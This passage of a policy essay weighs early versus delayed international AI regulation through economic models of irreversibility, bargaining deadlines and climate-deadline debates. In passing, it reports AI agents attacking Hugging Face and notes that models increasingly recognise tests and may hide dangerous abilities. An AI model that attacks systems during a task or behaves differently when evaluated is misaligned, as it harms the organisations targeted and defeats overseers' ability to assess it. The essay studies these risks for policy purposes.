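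However, the spread is too wide for the trend to establish a particular deadline. The earlier formula for a voluntary framework used an illustrative lead time of eighteen months. If we also assume, for the sake of argument, that danger begins at a horizon of one working month, the dates in the table put the deadline for governments to agree a text between September 2025 and September 2026. Guterres's date of November 2027 would then be at least fourteen months late. If the calculation instead starts from OpenAI's real-work horizon, with the same four-month doubling time, the deadline would be about May 2028, six months after his date.

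## Whether acting late costs more than acting early

A government can accept that dangerous AI may arrive soon and still have a good reason to wait, because next year's rules could draw on another year of evidence and bad rules are hard to remove. Anyone who argues that acting late does more harm than adopting imperfect safeguards early therefore has to weigh the risk of acting too late against the risk of acting too soon on a poor understanding of the problem. Scholars had worked out much of how to make this comparison for pollution and for other technologies long before anyone applied it to AI.

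### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify interfering. Once the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then investors have put money into the technology and other industries depend on it.

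Collingridge thought that a system of many small units leaves more options open than a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that standard, frontier AI will be hard to redirect. Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Investors have a reason to oppose rules that would leave their data centres idle. But AI is easier to correct than a power station in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it within hours.

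The policy analyst Adam Thierer thinks the dilemma is a loaded way of describing the problem because it implies a solution, which the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* quotes him as calling "preemptive control of new technologies while they are still young". That may be fair to some people who cite Collingridge, but according to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge himself wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose systems that tolerate mistakes and prefer decisions that can be corrected later. His advice is as much a reason to be wary of treaties that can't be changed as it is for technologies.

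### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious damage. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. It recommends no particular policy, so neither side in the argument over deadlines can claim its support.

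In Collingridge's account, a technology's effects become apparent with time, but Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a short wait will settle much about AI. Developers keep much of what they know private. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how little outsiders may learn even when a laboratory lets evaluators in.

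Some evidence will also never appear unless a government asks for it, so a government that waits for better data before making any rules delays the ones that would produce that data. This is a good argument for requiring reports early, but not for early prohibitions, which teach regulators much less. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have set up transparency and incident-reporting schemes, although these are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

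Evidence can also go out of date quickly. The report covers research published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining it. Still, a minister who read the report in February and decided to wait for signs of trouble would have seen them within five months.

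### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Economists can state precisely when waiting is worthwhile. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry published studies of projects that do irreversible damage, such as a dam that would flood a wild valley.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dam is worth 60. The valley will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, so its expected value is 50. If the government has to decide today, it should build. If it can wait until it knows the valley's value, it will keep a valley worth 100 and otherwise build the dam. The expected result is then

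½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80.

Waiting therefore adds 20, and is worthwhile if delaying the dam costs less than that. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Waiting stops the bulldozers in the valley, but companies can keep releasing AI models while a government delays a rule. The valley example therefore doesn't show that governments should put off regulating AI until they know more. The closer parallel to leaving the valley alone is slowing AI development or release, which usually requires a rule.

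In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about partly by scaling it up and partly by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. A company that holds back today can still stop tomorrow if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when a regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or what it wants, the best guaranteed outcome comes from a cap on the pace of scaling that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. In their model, however, the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly and faces no rival country with its own laboratories.

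Rules can have irreversible effects too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Permanent damage is a reason to act early, but if a policy forces people to spend money they cannot recover, that is a reason to wait until the policy is clearly worth having.

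In his basic model, the harm from pollution drifts unpredictably and the policy has a sunk cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the policy once harm reaches some level θ₀. The possibility of waiting raises that level to

θ* = θ₀ × γ / (γ − 1),

where γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. Take, for illustration, a discount rate of 4%, no upward trend in harm and yearly volatility of 20%. Then γ is 2, and harm has to reach twice the ordinary level before the policy is worth adopting. With volatility of 40%, it has to reach about 3.7 times that level. More uncertainty is thus a reason for more patience, contrary to what many advocates of precaution would expect.

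The result depends on the kind of harm in the model. Pollution builds up gradually, so a government that waits can watch the damage grow and step in when it crosses a threshold, which it can't do with a disaster that arrives all at once. The climate chapter of *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a technical text, gives a rule of thumb that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more when learning is slow and a tipping point may come fast. Hacking by AI agents produces plenty of evidence because attacks leave traces and the targets complain, whereas loss of control would produce little until it happened. On this rule of thumb, the case for early action is stronger for loss of control, even though there is less evidence of that danger.

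Political habit makes bad rules last longer. The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best time to adopt a policy more than permanent environmental damage does. The same could easily be true of an international AI agreement. If changing it required consensus, a single government that benefited from an obsolete test could keep that test in force. A voluntary framework is easier to abandon, so its mistakes do less harm.

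### A worked comparison

An invented example puts the two mistakes on one scale. Suppose that waiting a year would improve the rules by 5 units of benefit, that a disaster would cost 200 units, and that a rule adopted now would prevent a share *e* of that cost. Write *p* for the chance of a disaster during the year. Acting now saves 200*ep* units on average and gives up 5, so it is the better choice when

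*p* > 5 / (200*e*).

| Share of the disaster's cost that the early rule prevents (*e*) | Acting now is better if the year's chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.02 | No chance is high enough |

A perfect rule is worth adopting early even if the risk is small. A hurried rule that prevents a quarter of the damage needs four times as much risk to justify it as a perfect rule does. If the rule prevents less than 2.5% of the damage, waiting is better even when disaster is certain. People who argue that the risk is too high to wait therefore also need to show that the proposed safeguard would prevent a good part of the harm.

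The size of the disaster matters just as much. If it caused a loss of 2,000 units instead of 200, every percentage in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and a rule with *e* = 0.25 would pass at a risk of 1%. Supporters of urgent action often have losses on that scale or larger in mind. But if the disaster is large enough, almost any measure that helps at all will pass the test, however feeble it is. It is then more useful to compare the measure with other safeguards that the same diplomats could have negotiated in the same time.

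It is easy to pick the wrong year for *p*, because safeguards take time to start working after governments agree on them. With the illustrative lead time of eighteen months used earlier, a framework agreed in November 2027 would start to protect people in May 2029, and one agreed a year later would start in May 2030. The relevant *p* is therefore the risk between those two dates, when only the earlier framework would protect people. Someone who thinks 2028 will be the dangerous year has no reason to prefer the earlier framework, while someone who expects the danger to keep growing has a stronger reason to prefer it than this year's risk would suggest.

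The benefit of waiting may also shrink. If a second year of delay improved the rules by only 2 more units, a perfect rule would be worth adopting once the risk reached 1%, rather than 2.5%. Governments that expect to learn a lot in the coming year can reasonably wait, but they need to check afterwards whether they learned anything. If they can easily revise an early rule, they lose less than 5 units by not waiting.

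Many critics would object to putting any number on *p*. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The forecasts in the previous section differ by decades, which gives the critics some support. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to choose whether to wait, and if it waits, it is behaving as though *p* were below the threshold. It doesn't need an exact figure, only a judgment about whether *p* is above the threshold. If the threshold is 2.5%, the difference between a 10% risk and a 40% risk matters little because both are well above it. The critics' objection is much stronger if the threshold is 25%, because the choice then depends on which of those figures is closer to the truth.

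### What delay could make permanent

Advocates of early safeguards say some of the damage would be impossible to undo. In the press release of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Maria Ressa warned that "we may soon face epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violations", threats she described as irreversible. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, as saying the goal was to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen" rather than react to a major incident. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) describes the campaign as trying to stop the most dangerous uses before they become entrenched, which is also Collingridge's worry.

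Ressa's examples differ in how permanent they are. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic, and once a government recognised the outbreak, it would be too late for a rule to prevent it. Human rights violations also do lasting harm, but a government can still end them, so delay adds to the damage without making a later rule useless. It is harder to say whether a public that no longer knows what to believe could recover. The case for acting before the first incident is therefore most convincing for pandemics. Elsewhere, waiting for an incident is a harmful but workable way to learn, and much of aviation safety came about after crashes.

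The clearest irreversible step in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Users can remove safeguards from these models more easily than from closed ones, and can run them where nobody is monitoring. A ban that took effect a month after a developer published a dangerous model would come too late to contain it.

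However, open release helps researchers and developers who lack resources, and it lets more outsiders study capable models, which produces some of the missing evidence. Most releases do no catastrophic harm. A government would need a safeguard in place before the first truly dangerous release, and the date of that release is as uncertain as the dates in the previous section. A rule that stopped all open releases as a precaution would give up the benefits of the harmless ones.

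Advocates also fear that firms and states will come to depend on AI. The civil-society article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that increasingly human-like agents already encourage dependency. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised study of 2,784 people that provides evidence for one part of the mechanism. Participants labelling data with AI help were less likely to fix the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI.

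The experiment concerned people's attention during a single task. It does not show that a ministry or a bank would be unable to stop using AI, and Bengio and colleagues call the wider consequences of lost human skills highly speculative. The modest growth in AI use among American firms, reported earlier, suggests that such dependence is growing slowly, at least in business. The risk of dependence is a reason to keep staff trained and manual procedures working, but a weak reason for a deadline in the next year.

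Power is different because the people who gain it can use it to resist later rules. Guterres told delegates at the Geneva dialogue that computing power, data and talent are concentrated in a few companies and countries, and said, "The longer we wait, the harder that concentration sets." *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* names the concentration of power as one of three global threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Bengio spoke on 23 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, and told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

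Bengio proposed that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. At present, the technology advances while governments look for proof of danger, but under Bengio's rule the developer would have to wait until it had proof of safety. However, Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Regulators might therefore have to refuse every frontier model if they applied the requirement strictly, and it might become a formality if they accepted whatever evidence companies could supply.

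Advocates also point to the speed of AI progress. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said of the pace of AI and the changes it brings that "never in the future will we move as slow as we are moving now". If AI progress accelerates, a year's delay will allow more change later than it does today. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, they asked governments and industry to start building guardrails and institutions to prepare for changes over the next ten years. Their appeal is to start work now, which is easier to defend than a requirement to finish by a particular date.

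### What an early rule could get wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument for patience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies took decades to transform economies because people and institutions adapted slowly. If they are right, governments have time to learn. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning measures that help people withstand and recover from harm. Many of these measures would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. One example is the computer incident response teams Gill mentioned before Bridgetown, which most low-income countries lack.

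However, the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do harm before any business adopts them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that potential victims need better defences whoever attacks them, and that efforts should not concentrate on controlling the model. That answer is reasonable for hacking, where a company can patch its software, but less reassuring for a pandemic, where the equivalent is a vaccine that billions of people need.

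Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*. They still disagreed about how soon extremely powerful AI might arrive, but they agreed that transparency and reporting by companies would be beneficial and that governments should build the capacity to follow the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People with very different expectations support these measures, and waiting a year would probably not change that, so there is little reason to delay them.

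Prohibitions and technical standards are more likely to target the wrong thing. Until recently, most improvements in AI came from training larger models on more data. Bengio and colleagues report that gains now increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from using more computing power when the model runs. If governments had agreed in 2023 to regulate models only by the computing power used in initial training, they would have based their rules on a measure that was becoming less important. A treaty that required models to pass a fixed set of tests would similarly become less useful once models could recognise the tests.

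Advocates accept that some red lines would be mistakes. In an online exchange, Segerie discussed a proposal that AI should never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. He said the wording came from a representative at the UN Security Council, not from his campaign, and conceded that "some red lines are pretty useless, some might even be net negative". Read literally, the proposal could forbid an AI system from teaching chemistry, since some chemistry is useful for making weapons.

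In the worked example, a red line that increased the danger would have a negative *e*, and no level of risk could justify it. Segerie replied that the campaign had given concrete examples and that its critic had not cited them. But those examples are not in the text that people signed, so a government could sign the Call and still propose a useless red line.

Another objection is that early rules would help the largest companies. In the Mail & Guardian article *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah reports that some political and technology leaders suspect the leading laboratories of wanting rules that entrench their dominance. If a safety audit cost $5 million, for example, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Officials who write rules in a hurry may also rely heavily on the big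 laboratories, which have most of the information.

One remedy is to apply the audit only above a capability threshold, so that small developers with weaker models are exempt. This works as long as strong models remain expensive to build. Bengio also distrusts the companies but draws the opposite conclusion. He told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour of recent agents. He called for scientific independence from the companies, licences and compulsory liability insurance. Independence would reduce the laboratories' influence over the rules, but licences and insurance are fixed costs that favour them over small developers. Someone who worries mainly about concentrated power could reasonably support the independent experts and oppose the licences.

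The United States government emphasises the benefits that rules might prevent. Mail & Guardian reports that an American executive order of June 2026 combined support for AI innovation with security measures and rejected "overly burdensome regulation". This is an objection to heavy rules more than to early ones, and almost nobody defends rules they consider excessive. But it shows that the government worries more about losing those benefits than about acting too late. Ohemeng-Boamah replies that such concerns deserve serious consideration but do not justify having no rules.

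The lost benefits could be large. Guterres himself said in Geneva that a mother in a rural clinic can have her scan read within minutes, and that AI could compress decades of development into years. If a hurried rule kept such a service out of that clinic, people could die because of the delay, just as they could in an accident. In the worked example, losing 5 units of benefit during the year, on top of the 5 from waiting, would double every threshold in the table.

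Advocates answer that rules can help a technology spread. Guterres argued that aviation and medicine earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, and that incompatible national rules raise costs for everyone. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, was asked at a panel with Segerie whether red lines would stop innovation. Communications of the ACM reports that he said "Unregulated, unbridled AI development" was not the same as progress. These replies are persuasive against the claim that all regulation harms innovation, but they do not show that a given rule would do more good than harm. A common international standard also reduces costs only if it replaces the national rules.

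Suppose, again with invented figures, that the voluntary framework would prevent only 5% of the disaster's damage, but that governments could revise it so easily that agreeing it a year early would lose only half a unit. Suppose also that the enforced red lines would prevent 50% of the damage, and that agreeing them a year early would lose the full 5 units. Each would then be worth agreeing early once the yearly risk of disaster exceeded 5%. If the framework prevented only 1% of the damage, its threshold would rise to 25%. The case for agreeing the framework early therefore depends on the parts that would prevent harm, above all independent oversight.

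## How a deadline changes a negotiation

A government may accept that a safeguard is worth agreeing on early and still put it off, because other business is more pressing or because it hopes for better terms. Supporters of a deadline expect it to end such delays. Bargainers in experiments tend to settle as time runs out, but the experimenters give them a reason to meet the deadline, and governments often have no such reason.

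### Agreements at the last minute

The best-known experiments are those that Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published in 1988. Pairs of people bargained anonymously by computer over how to divide lottery tickets for a cash prize. Each pair had a fixed number of minutes to agree and got nothing if it failed. Agreements clustered in the final seconds, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. Changes in the bargaining conditions affected the terms of the agreements far more than their timing. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In one sample of court cases that Williams described in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

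Waiting like this can be rational. If neither side loses anything by waiting, whoever makes the last possible offer can leave the other to choose between a poor share and nothing. Both therefore have a reason to save their concessions for the end. Economic models in which one side does not know what the other would accept also predict a rush of deals at the deadline. In these models, when the outcome of missing the deadline is worse, people make more deals and leave a larger share of those deals to the last moment.

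The deadline effect shows when people agree, but not whether the deadline produced agreements that would otherwise have failed. People who know they have ten minutes may use all ten. Researchers would have to vary the deadline itself to find out, and economists have rarely done so. Psychologists and management scholars have studied time pressure more often, but many of their experiments gave people little real money to gain or lose.

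Don Moore has studied final deadlines, after which a negotiation is over. The title of his 2004 paper, *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, implies that many negotiators think they should hide such a deadline from the other side. In *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, Francesca Gino and Moore varied how much time pressure negotiators were under, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, even if their alternatives were poor.

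The likely reason is that a final deadline binds everyone. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, which draws on Gino and Moore's research, distinguishes a final deadline from a time cost, such as a hotel bill that only one delegation pays. If my train leaves at six and we have no deal by then, you lose the deal too, so you have a reason to hurry once you know about the train. Guterres's date of November 2027 is public but not final in this sense, because governments can keep talking in December 2027 and lose only time.

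Experiments in which two people divide a prize are also a poor model of negotiations among 193 governments. In the laboratory, everyone knows what counts as an agreement, and a computer ends the session. A delegation has to consult ministries at home and perhaps persuade a parliament, and it may not know how much its own government would accept. Most importantly, diplomats can meet a deadline by signing a vague text and leaving the details for later, whereas people in an experiment have to settle the amounts and cannot just agree to share the money "fairly". A rush of signatures before a deadline may therefore produce a text that settles very little. The experiments make it plausible that concessions come late, but they don't show whether governments treat a deadline as real.

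### Who loses if the date passes

Suppose two states are negotiating an AI safeguard. State A values a deal at 10 and no deal at 0. State B values the deal at 4 and no deal at 5, perhaps because it hosts a leading laboratory and expects to profit from the absence of rules. No deadline will persuade B to sign, because B keeps its 5 whether the talks continue past the deadline or end for good.

The date puts pressure on A instead, because A has 10 to lose. To get B's signature in time, A might accept a weaker text that is worth 6 to each of them. A deadline can therefore produce an agreement by leading A to drop the parts B dislikes, which may be the parts that would prevent harm.

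A penalty for having no deal changes B's choice. If the penalty is 3, refusing is worth only 2, and B is better off accepting the original text, which is worth 4. Any penalty above 1 would be enough. The deadline then matters because it sets when the penalty starts. Without a deadline, B could avoid the penalty indefinitely by saying that it was still studying the proposal.

A could also pay B. If A transferred 2 units of its gain, A would have 8 and B would have 6, so both would prefer the deal to none. The proposed fund for AI capacity-building works somewhat like this for poorer countries. But most of those countries have no frontier laboratory to protect, and winning over a country that has one would take a far larger payment.

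Real bargainers may respond less than this arithmetic suggests. In an experiment that randomly drew the payoffs for failing to agree, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that people responded to changes in those payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts. The experiment did not test whether states sign treaties, but its result is a reason to set a penalty above the bare minimum. A penalty of 1.5 should be enough for B, because it lowers the value of refusing to 3.5. But if B's government gave the penalty only half its weight, refusing would seem to be worth 4.25, and B would still refuse.

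A deadline with no penalty can still help if a government would gain from the deal but hasn't got round to it. Berman (2016) describes a test at Kiva, which raises interest-free loans for small businesses in the United States. Adding a deadline to an email about unfinished applications led 24% more people to complete them. If applicants had been short of time, a deadline should have reduced that number, so they probably just hadn't made the form a priority. Officials who already favour common incident reports might respond to a deadline in the same way, but officials who oppose them lack the motive that applicants had, since the applicants wanted the loan.

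### Why lasting agreements take longer

Governments that all prefer some agreement to none may still take years to choose one, because each hopes the others will give way on the details. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that expecting a long future together can make an agreement harder to reach, since the details matter more the longer they will bind each state. Earlier theorists had stressed that such states cooperate more easily because each can punish the other later for cheating, and Fearon accepts that this makes an agreement easier to enforce.

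His model has two states and two versions of a deal, each state preferring a different one. Until one of them gives way, both bear the cost of having no deal. Write *s* for the yearly difference between a state's preferred version and the other one, on a scale where the benefits to be shared add up to 1. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the yearly costs of having no deal, and *r* the rate at which governments discount the future. If the states don't settle at once, the average delay in years is

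*s* / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *s*)).

In Fearon's example, *s* is 1, each cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10%. The average delay is one year, and the chance of a deal within that year is 63%. If governments care more about the future and discount it at 5%, the average delay doubles to two years and the chance of a deal in the first year falls to 39%.

A penalty for having no deal raises *c*, but naming a date alone changes none of these quantities. If each state's cost rose from 5 to 10, the average delay at the original discount rate would fall from a year to six months. Making the agreement shorter-lived also reduces delay, since a state has less reason to spend years fighting over terms that will soon expire. On this reasoning, we would expect governments to agree much sooner on a voluntary, easily revised framework than on permanent, enforceable red lines. They may still bargain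 hard over the framework if they expect it to become the template for binding law.

Delay also lets a state show how little it needs the agreement. In another version of the model, each state knows how much it loses without a deal but not how much the other loses, and the losses lie between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and a state with a loss of 1.1 holds out for about seventeen. A country confident of its lead in AI would have a reason to behave like the more patient state.

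Governments that doubt they could detect cheating have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them instead to discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague agreements for political purposes or not negotiate at all. A proposal to forbid AI behaviours that nobody can reliably test for could lead to any of these outcomes. If a deadline has any effect in that case, it is probably to make governments sign a vague agreement sooner.

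Fearon's result depends on the deal having only two possible versions. If states can choose any compromise between them, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. He also acknowledges other causes of delay, including technical disagreement and the time needed to build political support at home, both of which are likely in talks about AI. His evidence consists of broad comparisons. Negotiations over borders and civil wars, where a settlement should last for decades, often drag on, while governments quickly agree on short-lived actions such as stabilising a currency. These cases fit the theory, but they differ in many other ways.

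Tingley, in the spirit of Fearon's work, argues that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A rival that cares more about the future therefore has more reason to choose conflict now, even though both states would be better off without it. Tingley was writing about war, but a government that expects another to pull ahead in AI might distrust a safeguards agreement for the same reason and prefer to keep racing.

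### Who sets the date

Negotiators often set their own deadlines. These help to organise the work, but everyone at the table knows that the people who set them can move them. Fearon calls such dates "largely useless" for drawing out final offers in world trade talks. In those talks, the approaching expiry of American negotiators' authority from Congress brought out key concessions in 1967, but not in the early 1990s.

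A deadline puts more pressure on negotiators when the body that sets it can penalize delay. A legislature can let its negotiators' authority lapse, a funder can withdraw money, and a large economy can restrict access to its market. The body has to be willing to carry out its threat even though doing so usually hurts its own side too. If companies in economy A depend on AI models from economy B, A loses something by shutting those models out, and B will estimate whether A would really do it.

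Guterres and the Red Lines campaigners have no such power over governments. In the two-state example, their deadlines would change none of the four values unless missing them damaged B's reputation. The deadlines have to work by influencing people who do have power, or by helping governments that already want an agreement.

A deadline can set an agenda. Ministers have more problems than they have time to address, and when the head of the UN calls for a deadline, officials have a reason to put AI safeguards on the programme of a meeting that was already planned. The Kiva result supports this use of a date, though only by analogy. A specific request is easier to put on a programme than a general wish for progress, and the 2027 meetings that Gill listed are natural places for it.

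A date can also help allies coordinate. Some safeguards, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents, are useful to a country only if others adopt them. Each government may be willing to change its forms but reluctant to do so alone. If they all know that the others are aiming for November 2027, each can prepare with more confidence that its work will not be wasted. Governments don't need to threaten each other, because none gains by staying out once enough others have joined. The same is true of the common terminology and comparable evaluations that Gill described. It is not true of independent oversight of frontier models, because a country with a leading laboratory could benefit from refusing oversight while others accepted it.

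Finally, a missed deadline gives critics of governments something definite to point to. Fearon cites John Evans, who concluded from trade talks in the 1960s that delay makes it more politically damaging for any one state to appear to cause a failure. In the two-state example, a government that fears embarrassment at home or abroad might treat that damage as a penalty. B would sign if avoiding the penalty were worth more than 1 to it.

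For that to happen, people must be able to see who caused the failure. In trade talks between a few large economies, everyone could tell which side was refusing to compromise. If 193 states fail to produce a framework by November 2027, each can blame the others, and a state that quietly weakened the text may go unnoticed. Journalists and campaigners could help people assign blame more precisely by publishing what each government proposed and opposed. Assigning blame will be harder if governments treat holding a meeting as success, which Guterres's request to "begin discussions" allows.

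### What critics of climate deadlines feared

Climate campaigners have used deadlines for longer than AI campaigners, and some researchers think the deadlines did harm. In October 2018 the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Headlines turned the early end of that range into a 12-year deadline to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) called this a political misuse of science and urged the IPCC to challenge it openly.

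They traced how the date came about. In 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists and officials later expressed the danger as a temperature, then as a budget of carbon dioxide the world could still emit, and finally as the time left before that budget ran out. Each step made the problem easier to grasp, but by the last one, people could mistake the estimated date when warming would pass a chosen level for the date when it would be too late to act.

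Asayama and colleagues feared that people would become cynical once such a date passed without the expected disaster, and that climate science would lose credibility. They argued that most damage from climate change is likely to be gradual or intermittent, so the image of a cliff edge is wrong. Campaigners had already faced this problem with an earlier date. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. When that deadline arrived, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) returned to their essay and asked what should happen next.

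A deadline can also do harm before it passes. Asayama and colleagues warned that politicians could use talk of a climate emergency to justify authoritarian rule or solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet without reducing emissions. Geoengineering would let governments appear to meet the deadline, but it would only delay the problem until they removed carbon from the air on a large scale. Governments could also redefine success to let temperatures exceed the limit temporarily. Even if they did neither, a countdown encourages officials to judge a policy by whether it meets the date and to neglect whether it is fair or sustainable.

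Asayama and colleagues argued that public cynicism could result, but they did not measure it. They also conceded that translating danger into a deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, citing the youth climate movement as evidence. So the same date may have mobilised some people and put off others. Asayama and colleagues expected it to reach mainly those who were already worried and to alienate the rest.

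Few people replied to them directly. Dierickx (2019), in a personal blog post titled *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, pointed out that social movements and climate negotiations were already built around a temperature target, and asked why anyone would work against that. He considered the objections "fairly conservative". A limit on warming does imply some limit on time, but it doesn't justify treating the early end of a range as the moment when action becomes useless.

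A better defence of near dates comes from climate research. According to Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations*, Joeri Rogelj and his colleagues criticised climate strategies that aim at 2100 because they could allow dangerous warming in the next few decades and leave later generations to reverse it. Rogelj's group wanted goals for the coming decades instead. A distant date appeals to politicians because they will have left office before anyone can check whether they met it.

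That defence applies to AI at least as well, because a 2040 target for international safeguards would require almost nothing of today's governments. But it does not show that a one-year deadline is right, since Rogelj's group was comparing targets decades away with targets most of a century away.

The worry about cynicism applies to AI too, but it depends on what people say will happen on the date. The Red Lines campaign asked for an agreement by the end of 2026 and did not predict a catastrophe on 1 January 2027. When the date passes, its supporters can truthfully say that governments failed to act, whether or not a disaster follows. They would lose more credibility if they had told the public that 2026 was the last chance. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 are taking a larger risk of losing credibility, and a deadline based on their forecasts would carry the same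 risk.

The objection to treating a deadline as a cliff edge is weaker for AI than for climate, because some AI safeguards would have a real cut-off, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. But nobody knows when that will happen. Climate scientists could base their countdown on measured warming and emissions, while governments have no comparable measure of how much time they have left with AI.

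AI could also give governments an excuse for emergency measures. If officials declare that time has run out, they may find it easier to take control of laboratories in secret or reserve powerful models for a few favoured companies. Some urgent action would be reasonable, such as isolating a model that had attacked other computers. The risk is greater if a deadline creates a sense of emergency without specifying what anyone may do about it. Governments can reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand on limited powers that expire.

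The most immediate problem for Guterres's framework is that states may settle for whatever they can agree on by the deadline. They could adopt common definitions and a reporting template by November 2027, leave independent oversight for later talks, and announce that they had finished on time.

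## How earlier international deadlines turned out

Before Bridgetown, Guterres had set governments one deadline on AI. In 2023 he asked them for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and that deadline expires this month. Governments have met some other international deadlines, so their record is a better guide than laboratory bargaining experiments to whether a deadline makes them act.

### Autonomous weapons

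A UN human rights expert raised the problem of autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments took it up in Geneva the next year, as Renata Dwan recalled in an interview with Goldberg. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially inhumane weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

The 2026 date came from outside those talks. In the New Agenda for Peace, which the United Nations published in July 2023, Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and regulate the others. That October, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked leaders to start negotiations and finish them by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*.

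Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that Guterres wanted a binding instrument negotiated and concluded by the end of 2026, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. The Associated Press instead reported, in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, that he had set a 2026 deadline for "launching negotiations". This contradicts both Nakamitsu's account and the wording of the New Agenda.

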